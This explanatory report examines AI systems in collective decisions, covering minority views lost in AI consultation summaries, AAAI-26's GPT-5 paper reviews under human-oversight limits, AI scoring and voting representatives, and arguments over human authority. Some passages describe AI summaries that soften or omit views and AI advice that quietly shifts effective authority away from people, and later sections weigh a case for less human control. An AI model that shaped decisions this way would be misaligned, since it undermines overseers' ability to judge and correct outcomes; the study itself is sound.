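People can't rate every summary against every opinion, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on these ratings to predict them. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and scores the summary from 0 to 1 on each quality. The researchers used it to test 18 models, from a tiny version of Qwen3 to GPT-5.

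To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority views in two separate ways, by asking people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them and by using software to find opinions with unusual content.

All 18 models represented self-declared minorities less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Most models also represented people with unusual opinions less well, and the average gap was 0.03 points on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002 points.

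The differences between models are small too. The best of the 18 scored 0.622 across the four qualities and the worst 0.550. On tariffs, being in the minority could reduce a person's representation by about as much as switching from the best model to the worst. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The judge is the weak point, because its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings. That is much better than the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 0.20, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. This is partly because only one person made each rating, so the ratings are noisy. The judge could also be less accurate on unusual opinions, which are the ones at issue here, because they are rare in its training data. Many self-declared minority opinions were also hesitant ("I'm not sure..."), which makes it hard for anyone to decide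 whether a summary has captured them.

DeliberationBank shows that models can under-represent minority views even when no officials are involved. Any short summary has more room for common views than for rare ones, and the study had no summaries by human analysts for comparison, so it doesn't show that models do this more than people would. In Canada's case, the models may plausibly have caused some of the omissions, alongside the officials.

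### When a summary changes what readers choose

A lost or softened view matters more if it changes what the reader does. Alessa (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested this by asking 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios after reading either original reviews or AI summaries of them. They said yes in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and in 52.3% after reading the original, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The paper's "32% more likely" is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is 60%.

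According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers picked cases in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, for example from negative to positive, so the result doesn't show that AI summaries generally make people buy things. Such changes are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four small or old models summarised 1,000 reviews of electronics, and only 1% to 2% of summaries turned a negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral. For three of the four models, summaries made reviews sound worse about as often as better.

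The experiment shows that a summary with the wrong tone can strongly affect someone who reads nothing else, but it doesn't show how often this happens, especially with current models.

The study of shoppers applies more to a minister who sees only a summary of 2,757 responses than to a committee whose members were at the meeting. But unlike the minister, the shoppers had nothing at stake and nobody to discuss the choice with. An error in summarising one review is also weak evidence of how a summary would change the tone of thousands of consultation responses. The more relevant finding may be that strong praise often became neutral when summarised. If models do the same to strong objections, a minister could learn that a concern exists without learning how much people care about it.

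### Questions for Google's executives

Google's staff meetings are a workplace example of AI summaries limiting what people can vote for. Employees used to post questions for executives in a tool called Dory and vote for the ones they wanted answered. *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings*, a Fortune report (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), describes how the company replaced Dory in April 2024 with Ask, which uses AI to merge similar questions into one. Employees can still see the original questions but can vote only for the AI's versions.

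Several employees told Business Insider that the merged questions were softer and easier for executives to answer. A Google spokesperson denied this and said the tool reduced repetition, executives still faced direct questions on tough issues, and twice as many employees now asked questions and voted. Both accounts could be true, because merging ten versions of a question about layoffs stops them from splitting the vote, the way the two bus options split it, but may also remove the detail that made one of them awkward. The evidence is a handful of anonymous complaints and a company's reply, and one employee thought the wording made no difference because executives had dodged questions for years.

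The rule about voting matters more, because employees, like members of a Habermas Machine group, can choose only from what the AI has written. Letting people vote for an original question as well as for the merged one would fix this with almost no extra work. Few might vote for an original, but those who thought the merged version had lost the point would be able to.

### Links back to the responses

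Mahajan has built an open-source tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, that links each claim in a summary to the responses closest to it, much as Zaghouani's design does for group statements. Such links are good for catching claims that no response supports or that overstate what people wrote.

Links from summary sentences to responses are much less useful for finding what is missing. A reader who follows every link from the six sentences on trust will reach plenty of responses about audits and certification, but none of the responses that no sentence matches. Finding those requires links from each response to the sentence that covers it, and a list of the responses that have no such link. The coverage score can be used to make a rough version of that list. An official could read the hundred lowest-scoring responses in an afternoon and decide which make a point that belongs in the report.

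The score works better as a way to find responses than as a target, because pasting six random quotations into the report would have raised it without improving the summary.

Publishing the raw responses also helps. Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that ISED put them on the government's open data portal. Mahajan and BetaKit could not have checked the summaries without them. The audit appeared about six weeks before the strategy, so the government had some time to act on it.

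### Reporting dissent separately

A summary could also have a section for views that conflict with its main findings. ISED's report has a similar passage near the end of its consultation chapter, which says that stakeholders "were divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". This is fair but too general to be of much use. An official working on schools would learn that critics exist, but nothing about the 173 people who objected to how schools adopt technology. Dissent is more useful when it appears next to the finding it disputes, with the number of people who raised it. Giving the number also keeps readers from mistaking five angry responses for a widespread view.

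Asking the model to be fair may not be enough. The product-review experiment tested 18 ways of reducing distortion, and UC San Diego reports that none worked in every case and some caused other problems. One of the better methods split the source text into three parts and gave each an equal share of the summary. A department could do something similar with groups of responses.

It would then have to decide how small a group can be and still get a sentence. The most distrustful cluster made up 7% of the people who answered on trust. Its proportional share of a six-sentence summary is less than half a sentence, so someone could defend leaving it out as proportionate. Including it means deciding that a view deserves space for what it adds, not just for how many people hold it. If a model makes that decision by default, readers don't get the explanation an official could give.

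It also matters which minority is protected. In DeliberationBank, the people who felt they were in a minority and the people whose opinions were unusual overlapped by less than 10%. Software that looks for unusual text would therefore have missed most of those who felt they were in a minority, while a survey question about that feeling would have missed most of the unusual ideas. Using both adds little work, since the survey question is a single tick box.

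### Letting contributors correct the summary

Asking contributors is a better test than any score of whether a summary includes their point. In the Habermas Machine experiments, groups preferred statements that used their critiques, but those groups had about five members, and the consultation's 11,383 contributors can't all edit a six-sentence summary. Mahajan's tool can generate a page where each person checks whether the summary reflects what they wrote, but Mahajan only proposes this check and hasn't tested it on contributors. If everyone gets the link, replies will mostly come from people with time and strong feelings, or from organisations with staff to do it.

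A random sample would avoid some of that. ISED could have collected contact details and sent each draft to 20 randomly chosen people from every cluster, or 320 people across the two topics. It could have asked them whether any sentence made their point and, if none did, to write one that would. If most of the 20 from the distrustful cluster said no, officials would know before publication that the summary had a gap, and they would have some suggested wording. If most said yes, the 88.1% would reflect a fault in the score.

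## The AAAI-26 conference: AI reviews papers and people accept or reject them

A scientific conference has to reach a separate verdict on every submission, and authors can read the reviews behind it, whereas a consultation summary condenses thousands of responses into a few sentences. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest AI conferences. For AAAI-26, held in Singapore in January 2026, GPT-5 wrote an extra review of every main-track paper that went to full review. People then decided which papers to accept.

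### How a paper gets accepted

Reviewers, who form the program committee, each write a critique of a paper, rate it and recommend acceptance or rejection. A senior program committee (SPC) member reads all the paper's reviews and recommends a decision. An area chair then makes another recommendation, keeping standards consistent across a batch of papers.

AAAI-26 reviewed papers in two phases. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers matched each paper with three reviewers and one SPC member in Phase 1. The conference then rejected the weakest papers without hearing from their authors. The rest went to additional reviewers in Phase 2. AAAI (2025) told authors that these reviewers had to submit their own reviews before seeing the earlier ones. Authors then had 2,500 characters in total to answer all the reviews,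 and the reviewers discussed the paper before the senior members made their recommendations.

AAAI (2025) told authors that those recommendations are not averages of the reviewers' scores. Senior members also weigh the text of the reviews, the authors' response and the discussion, so a review without a score can still affect the decision.

### Two jobs and four limits

AAAI (2025) announced the AI pilot in May 2025, three months before reviewing began. The AI would write one labelled review per paper in Phase 1 and later summarise the reviewers' discussion for SPC members. The announcement also set four limits.

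AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* and its instructions to reviewers confirm these limits. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) and *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) later described what happened.

| Limit announced in May 2025 | Later rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No scores from the AI | No recommendations either | The reviews contained neither |
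| No automated acceptance or rejection | People alone decide, including on who reaches Phase 2 | SPC members and area chairs decided |
| No human reviewers replaced | The AI review is an addition | Every paper had at least two human reviews, and every Phase 2 paper at least three |
| People review all AI text | SPC members remove harmful content | Organisers checked early output and any reviews that software flagged |

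There is no sign that AAAI broke the third limit by replacing human reviewers with the AI. AAAI first promised authors three reviewers in Phase 1, and its later instructions mention two human reviews plus the AI's, but the organisers matched three people to each paper. The whole committee also grew to over 28,000, nearly three times its size the year before, while submissions roughly doubled.

The fourth limit held less firmly. Before release, a second model (o4-mini) screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and the organisers read the ones it flagged. The model did not have the papers, so it couldn't tell whether a criticism was true. For most reviews, the first person to check this was probably the SPC member about to use the review.

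### How GPT-5 reviewed 22,977 papers in a day

For each paper, GPT-5 separately examined the argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and could search the web for related work. It then combined its findings into one review, checked that review for unsupported claims, and revised it. GPT-5 produced all 22,977 reviews in less than 24 hours, at under $1 each. OpenAI covered the cost by donating access to the model.

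Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. Its reviews caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a version that used a single prompt. It did best on correctness errors (76%) and worst on significance errors (45%). The step devoted to significance had caught 53% of those errors, so GPT-5 left out some of its findings when it condensed them into one review.

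No human reviewers took the same test. Two people inspected 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to report.

### Where people preferred the AI reviews

Every review, human or AI, came with a short questionnaire. Authors, reviewers, SPC members and area chairs could rate their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, including the first five below, and worse on three.

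| Criterion | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Suggestions on presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggestions on research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Humans better by 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Humans better by 0.22 |
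| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Humans better by 0.11 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught.

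Respondents chose whether to take part, and the team that built the system also ran the survey. Pooling the ratings can also distort the comparison, because authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. In an invented example, authors rate human reviews at 0 and AI reviews at 0.4, while committee members rate them at 0.8 and 1.0. The gap is 0.4 for authors and 0.2 for the committee, but 0.55 when all the responses are pooled. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found larger differences among authors. The preference for AI on technical points is probably real, but the pooled figures don't reliably measure its size.

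### How many people changed their minds

Only 13.8% of committee respondents agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. This is some evidence that people kept control of the judgement, but it is weaker than it looks, for three reasons.

A small share of reviewers can affect a large share of papers. If a paper has three reviewers and each has an independent 13.8% chance of changing their view, at least one will change their view on 36% of papers. Reviewers can change their view without changing their rating, so this is only a rough guide to how many papers could be affected.

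The survey also provides little evidence about the people who decide. Of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews, 1,305 came from ordinary reviewers, 117 from SPC members and 12 from area chairs. When a paper was rejected in Phase 1, its SPC member had seen the AI review before the decision, but its reviewers saw it only afterwards, too late to change their recommendations.

People may not notice what influenced them, as the charity groups showed. Every paper got an AI review, so there is no comparison group for testing whether the reviews changed decisions. To create one, AAAI would have had to hide some of the AI reviews from the senior members. Hiding a random tenth, about 2,300 reviews, would probably have been enough to detect a shift of three percentage points in the acceptance rate. AAAI could also have checked whether decisions followed the human scores less closely when the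 AI review was visible, since an AI review could change which papers get in without changing how many do.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, designed a randomised experiment for 2026, led by Biswas. Reviewers work with or without a language model, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which reviewers used one. The experiment will give better evidence about review quality, but its stated aim does not include measuring the effect on acceptance.

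### No published result on the discussion summaries

AAAI planned to give SPC members and area chairs an AI summary of each Phase 2 discussion, showing where the reviews agreed and differed. The May announcement described a summary of disagreements among human reviewers. By August, the instructions also included the AI-generated review, so the AI would be summarising a discussion that included its own review.

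It is unclear whether senior members ever received these summaries. Biswas and colleagues report no results on them, the survey had no question about them, and Jenkins and Taylor don't mention them. AAAI had promised to publish an analysis of the pilot, but there is none for the summary part.

The gap matters because a summary can change a decision by leaving things out, as the experiments with short records showed. The reviewers could not have corrected the summary, because only the senior members would see it. SPC members could still read the full discussion, though a busy one might not.

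### A review can persuade without a score

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that whoever criticises a paper should not turn that criticism into a recommendation on their own. AAAI's ban on AI scores and recommendations applies the same principle to AI reviews, so someone else has to read the criticism and decide how much it matters.

AAAI also said that its AI would not make subjective judgements, which is hard to reconcile with a review that lists strengths and weaknesses and assesses significance. Wang and colleagues class novelty and significance among the criteria that nobody can reliably verify when the decision is made. A comment that a paper "adds little to earlier work" gives an SPC member a verdict even if the review includes no score.

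Such a verdict is most likely to go unchallenged in Phase 1. The SPC member and area chair could read the AI review as soon as it was generated, but the authors and reviewers could not. If GPT-5 misread an equation, the people best placed to notice could not object before the paper was rejected. The SPC member also had only five days between the review deadline and the recommendation. People kept formal authority throughout, but under this kind of time pressure effective authority tends to shift to whoever supplies the analysis.

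Wang and colleagues also warn that early judgements of a paper may anchor later ones. Some evidence suggests that AI help shifts the scores people give. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a comparison in which human reviewers who used AI help scored a paper about 0.14 points higher than those who reviewed the same paper without it. The AI-assisted reviews also raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

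Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, model how this affects a decision. Each reviewer forms an opinion of a paper's quality, then moves it some way towards the AI's. Let *h* be the error variance of one reviewer's own opinion, *z* that of the AI's, and ω the weight that each reviewer gives the AI. In a simple version of the model, the average of *m* reviews has an error variance of:

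(1 − ω)²*h* / *m* + ω²*z*

More reviewers shrink the first term but not the second, because they all share the AI's mistakes. With three reviewers and an AI that is as accurate as each of them (*h* = *z* = 1), the results are:

| Weight on the AI | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.58 |

If each of the three reviewers gives the AI's opinion 25% weight, the AI improves their combined judgement exactly as much as one extra reviewer would. But a reviewer who wanted to make their own report as accurate as possible would choose 50%, and if all three did that, the gain would disappear.

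AAAI's timetable guards against this quite well, since reviewers wrote their first reviews without seeing the AI's. But it can't stop reviewers from consulting a chatbot privately. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses detection software's labels for 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a conference that allowed such help. The software labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated. If some AAAI reviewers also had AI write their reviews, the count of human reviews overstates the number of independent human judgements.

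### What the limit might cost

If AI reviews are better at finding technical errors, discounting them could let flawed papers through. The best evidence on whether they are comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a composite of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. However, GPT-5.2 is newer than the model AAAI used. It was also limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged 8.8, so it may have benefited from leaving out its weaker points.

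The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of points, compared with 3% for pairs of people. A conference that replaced its human reviewers with several AI ones would lose much of the variety that makes a panel useful.

AI reviewers also share a weakness in noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which waste human readers' time.

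None of this shows that the ban on scores made AAAI's decisions less accurate. The AI reviews still included all their criticisms, so if GPT-5 found a broken proof, the SPC member could read about it and reject the paper. A score would have added GPT-5's estimate of how much the flaw mattered, and respondents thought the AI was worse than people at telling minor issues from major ones. AI scores can also be higher than human ones. When Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review ICLR papers, the GPT-based agent gave an average score of 7.3, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

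The greater risk to accuracy is that a busy SPC member ignores a correct criticism or accepts a wrong one. AAAI could reduce both risks without asking the AI for a score. SPC members could record whether they had checked each serious technical criticism and what they found. Authors could also reply to the AI review before Phase 1 ends. Bhargava and colleagues propose a similar step for journals, in which authors would answer the AI's report before human reviewers begin. The AI reviews took a day to produce and Phase 1 reviewing lasted nearly three weeks, so there would have been time for replies.

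## Proposals to let AI rank, vote or decide for a group

AAAI let GPT-5 criticise papers but banned it from scoring them. Other proposals would let an AI score a group's ideas and keep the best, vote in a member's place, or make the final choice.

### AI that scores or shortlists ideas

*AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (Shaer, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in a university design course. Five teams of students wrote down ideas for devices to help people who work on the move, then added more with GPT-3. Afterwards GPT-4 rated all 148 ideas from 1 to 5 for relevance, innovation and insight. Three experts and six novices rated the same ideas without knowing which came from AI.

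GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.56 with the experts' and 0.55 with the novices', not far below the 0.60 between experts and novices. GPT-4 was better at spotting weak ideas than strong ones. Three of the experts' four lowest-ranked ideas were in its bottom six, but only one of their top four was near the top of its list. One team chose a sleep mask that changes temperature during a journey and vibrates before the wearer's stop. GPT-4 rated the mask 4.9 for innovation, while the novices gave it 3.8 and the experts 2.0.

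Shaer and colleagues conclude that teams could safely have discarded the ideas GPT-4 rated low, because none of the five ideas the teams chose was among them. Five ideas are too few to show this, since discarding a random quarter of the list would keep all five about 24% of the time. The teams also never saw the ratings, so the study can't show how they would have used them.

Newer models still have trouble judging quality. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares AI judges with a human panel on research proposals. The judge that agreed best with the panel, a Sonnet model, had a correlation of 0.46 and consistently scored proposals too low. Such judges may reproduce people's average scores without reliably telling strong proposals from weak ones, according to the paper. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also concludes that automated evaluators "do not yet measure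 scientific quality". The AI judges that Huang and colleagues used on the design teams' proposals did not detect the disadvantage of late access to AI.

The correlations of 0.56 and 0.46 come from different ideas and raters, so they don't show that models got worse. For anyone designing a shortlist, it matters more that GPT-4 scored high and Sonnet scored low. This doesn't affect which ideas make a top ten, but it changes how many clear a fixed pass mark.

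An AI's scores can also be one input among several. De Freitas and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis of 153 idea contests with over 74,000 submissions. Using a model that combined AI ratings with past expert ratings, reviewers could have found every finalist the sponsors chose while reading 28.4% fewer submissions than with a list sorted by average expert score. Most of that gain came from reweighting the experts' ratings to fit the sponsors' preferences, so the result supports the reweighting more than the use of a language model.

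### What written reasons did to screeners

The best evidence on AI screening in a real organisation comes from MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 48 entries picked at random from the 531 in Solve's 2024 health equity challenge. Of the 228 screeners, 72 were connected with Solve and nearly all the others were students. Each screened entries under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 alone, or with a recommendation and written reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry.

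Three of Solve's five criteria are mostly factual, such as whether the venture has at least a prototype. The other two require judgement about whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, calculated from the effects Lane and colleagues report. Screeners without AI did not see the recommendation.

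| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a judgement criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Reasons made screeners more likely to reject an entry on a matter of judgement, the kind of decision on which people working alone agreed with GPT-4 least. They made no clear difference to passes or to factual failures. Overall, AI help influenced the experts about as much as the students.

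External judges also rated the entries, so the researchers could check whether following the AI led to better choices. The results differ slightly across three versions of the research. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, screeners who saw recommendations without reasons chose better entries than both other groups. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both kinds of AI help beat no AI. In the 2026 version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, again only recommendations without reasons improved choices. It is therefore unclear whether AI with reasons is better than no AI. In all three versions, adding reasons to the recommendations made people follow them more but did not improve their choices.

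According to the 2026 version, written reasons "suppress productive overrides", cases where a person overrules a wrong recommendation. Screeners rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. De Freitas and colleagues add that the effect was strongest on borderline entries, where a second opinion is most useful.

The timer may have made this worse. GPT-4's reasons ran to about 200 words for each of the five criteria, so most people would need more than two and a half minutes to read them all, before looking at the entry. A committee with an hour per proposal might use the reasons better. Several screeners suggested in interviews that they should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This would take longer, and the experiment didn't test it.

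### AI that votes in a member's place

The Habermas Machine predicts how members would rank its drafts, but the members cast the votes. An AI representative would also cast the member's vote. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) analyses a design in which each member tells a personal AI something about what they want. Each AI then reports a preference, and the group's decision is the average of the reports.

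Describing one's preferences takes effort, so members choose how much to tell. Let θ be what a member wants, as a point on a line, and μ the AI's default guess about people in general. If the member reveals a share α of the relevant information, the AI reports, on average:

λ(α)θ + [1 − λ(α)]μ

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the member reveals more. A member's loss is the squared distance between θ and the group's decision, plus the cost of revealing information to the AI. That cost grows without limit as α approaches 1, so no member reveals everything, and the AI's default guess always has some influence.

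In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are planning a weekend. Call the AI's default guess 0, and let higher numbers mean a quieter weekend. With the functions that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations (λ = α and a cost of −ln(1 − α)), the model gives these results:

| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision by AI representatives | Decision if both take part directly |
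|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 67% | 2.00 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 81% | 0% | 1.22 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |

When Alice and Bob both want 3, they get 2, because each leaves some of the explaining to the other and the default guess fills in the rest. When they want opposite things, each explains more to stop the other from pulling the decision away, and the result is the same as if they had decided directly. In the middle row, Bob tells his AI nothing and still does better than he would in person, because Alice's AI understates what she wants.

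Chen and colleagues prove that representatives never fit the two members' combined preferences better than direct participation does, but they can still be worth using when taking part is a burden. In the first row, Alice and Bob are better off with representatives if the burden of attending is more than about 2.1 for each of them, on a scale where a decision that is off by 1 counts as a loss of 1. Better AI narrows the gap between representatives and direct participation. If telling the AI their preferences took a tenth of the effort, the decision in the first row would be 2.68.

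The model covers two people and one dimension. It assumes members are honest, in that they can hold information back but can't exaggerate. If Alice knew her AI would water down her view, she might overstate it.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) examined how well language models can stand in for human voters by comparing votes by GPT-4 and Llama 2 with those of people in an earlier voting experiment. The models' votes changed with the voting method and the order of the options, and they risked making the collective results less varied. Giving the models personas brought their votes closer to people's.

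Richer information about people helps a language model imitate them much better. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person. The model matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But two hours is far longer than most people would spend on casting a vote, and Alice and Bob hold back because of the time required.

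De Freitas and colleagues review newer research on simulated consumers, which finds that models estimate a population's average preferences reasonably well but not the differences between groups. Training a model on answers from different groups made the simulated groups more alike. "Digital twins", built from detailed profiles of particular people, chose the textbook-rational option far more often than those people did.

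Errors of this kind are tolerable in an opinion poll but serious in a representative, because a member's vote matters most when it differs from the average. In the council's transport vote, the result depended on the second choices of the two people who wanted cheaper buses. An AI that gave them the typical passenger's second choice could settle the vote wrongly, when asking them would take one question.

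### AI that makes the final choice

If MIT Solve's organisers removed the human screeners, GPT-4 would decide which entries pass. It would have rejected 28 of the 48 entries. Screeners without AI passed 68% of the entries they saw and agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time. Random decisions with the same two pass rates would agree 47% of the time, so the actual agreement was only slightly better than chance.

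GPT-4 may have been accurate despite its low agreement with the screeners. Its bare recommendations improved their choices, so they must have contained something the screeners had missed. But this improvement doesn't show that GPT-4 would have done better alone, because the screeners could still overrule it.

If no person could overrule GPT-4, whoever set the pass mark would decide how many applicants are rejected, and so would hold much of the effective authority. GPT-4 gave a confidence score for each of five criteria, and an entry needed at least 75% on all of them. Lane and colleagues chose that pass mark to match the organisers' aim of removing more than half of the entries, and they call it "somewhat arbitrary".

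Luck would also matter more, since an applicant could fail on one run and pass on the next with the same prompt. When Shaer and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the same ideas 29 times, its ratings agreed only moderately across runs, at 0.40 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging several runs would be a simple remedy.

An AI can choose very accurately when a group has agreed on its criteria and recorded all the facts. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did so in Imel and colleagues' purchasing decisions, which had a fixed scoring rule, once the name tags were removed. A group dividing money between a women's fund and a rainforest has no such rule to give the AI unless its members first settle most of the question themselves.

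### Whether people and AI decide better together

Most organisations would rather have AI advise a person than replace one. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It did worse on decision tasks (−0.27) and better on content creation tasks (+0.19), although the gain could be due to chance and only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks.

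A loss on decision tasks can mean that people overruled a more accurate AI, which is an argument for letting the AI decide rather than for the usual arrangement, in which AI drafts and people decide. Across the meta-analysis, combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so the AI was most accurate alone. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

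The meta-analysis also measured performance on tasks that researchers could score, so its results can't determine what a group should want. Its experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many used AI systems much weaker than today's.

Later work found that the same GPT-4 recommendations helped Solve's screeners more without reasons than with them, so the form of the advice matters. It also suggests that people can limit what a better model achieves, even on tasks other than decisions. Fuqua's *Algorithm Blues 54* reports on a study by Merali that graded work on a seven-point scale. Unassisted people scored about 3.5, and the strongest models working alone scored above 6 on tasks that did not require an AI agent. People using AI scored about 4.35, whether their model was weak or strong.

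That is a large loss from adding a person, by Vaccaro and colleagues' standard. The advantage they found for creation tasks may therefore depend on how good the AI is, and may disappear as models improve.

### Four reasons for human authority

Accuracy is the reason people give most readily for keeping a human in charge. Members may know things that never reached the AI, such as which supplier let them down last year, and they may have better judgement on the task. AI progress weakens this reason more than any other. On some tasks AI is already more accurate than people, and a human veto lowers accuracy whenever it is used to overrule a correct answer.

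A second reason is that some decisions depend on the members' values. No expert can tell a group how much to care about rainforests, or whether a design team should prefer one excellent proposal to four good ones. Better AI will weaken this reason in part, because it will predict people's preferences more accurately. But a prediction is correct only if it matches what the members would choose, so their choice remains the standard for checking it. People also often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI that votes based on an interview from last month would miss this.

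Accountability is different because it doesn't depend on who judges best. Someone has to explain the decision to those it affects, correct it if it was wrong, and face consequences such as losing an election or a job. An AI can write an explanation but can't face those consequences, and progress in AI does little to change this. However, accountability doesn't require a person to make every choice. Solve's directors could answer for an automatic screen if they had set its pass mark, checked its results and kept the power to switch it off.

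Members have also consented to a particular way of deciding. A resident who loses a council vote usually accepts the result because the council has the right to decide, even if it decided badly. An AI model doesn't gain that right by being more accurate. But if every member of a club agreed to let an AI divide the budget, and could end the arrangement at any time, their consent would be a reason to let it.

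As AI improves, the accuracy argument for human authority may disappear on many tasks, and the argument from values will become narrower. The arguments from accountability and consent will still apply until people change their institutions or their views.

### How much control people want

Surveys can show what people would agree to. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples of about 1,500 people in Switzerland how seven kinds of decision should be made, such as granting a loan, choosing whom to interview for a job, or releasing a prisoner. They ran the survey in early 2022 and again in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The table shows the average across the seven decisions.

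| Preferred arrangement | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human decides | 18% | 26% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| AI decides, and a human checks and can step in | 30% | 26% |
| Only AI decides | 8% | 7% |

Two thirds of people surveyed in 2023 wanted some combination of human and AI, and very few wanted AI alone. The main change was a rise in the share who wanted no AI at all, which reached about 40% for the most serious decisions, such as medical diagnosis and releasing a prisoner. The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, and opinions may have changed again since then.

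The totals don't show that people who accept AI disagree about its role. Some want AI to advise and a person to decide, while others want AI to decide first and a person to check. The order matters because people who see a verdict first tend to move towards it, as Solve's screeners did.

None of the seven scenarios involved a group making a choice for itself. *Designing Support for Human-AI Idea Selection*, by Young-Ng, Zhu and colleagues, comes closer, although it tested only 12 people. Participants brainstormed alone and in pairs with an assistant based on gpt-3.5-turbo, which could add ideas to a shared map but not edit or delete any. Most wanted a fairly passive AI and human control over the final selection, but they were more open to help at earlier stages, such as filtering and merging similar ideas.

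This preference matches the usual division of labour, but it may not give people the control they want. Merging and filtering can determine the result of a vote, as with the council's two bus options, and participants in the pilot may not have seen merging as part of the decision. One participant also felt more confident after choosing an AI idea, because it felt like "agreeing with an AI idea", which suggests that people can want to make the final decision and still look to the AI for reassurance about it.

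### The case for less human control

Human judges have faults too. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, scientists who assessed AI-generated research ideas marked down novel ones and preferred those that resembled their own work. Solve's unassisted screeners passed 68% of entries, although the organisers wanted to remove more than half. Some said in interviews that they gave entries the benefit of the doubt, which left more work for the next stage. Tiredness and overload also make human judgement worse, especially of novel ideas.

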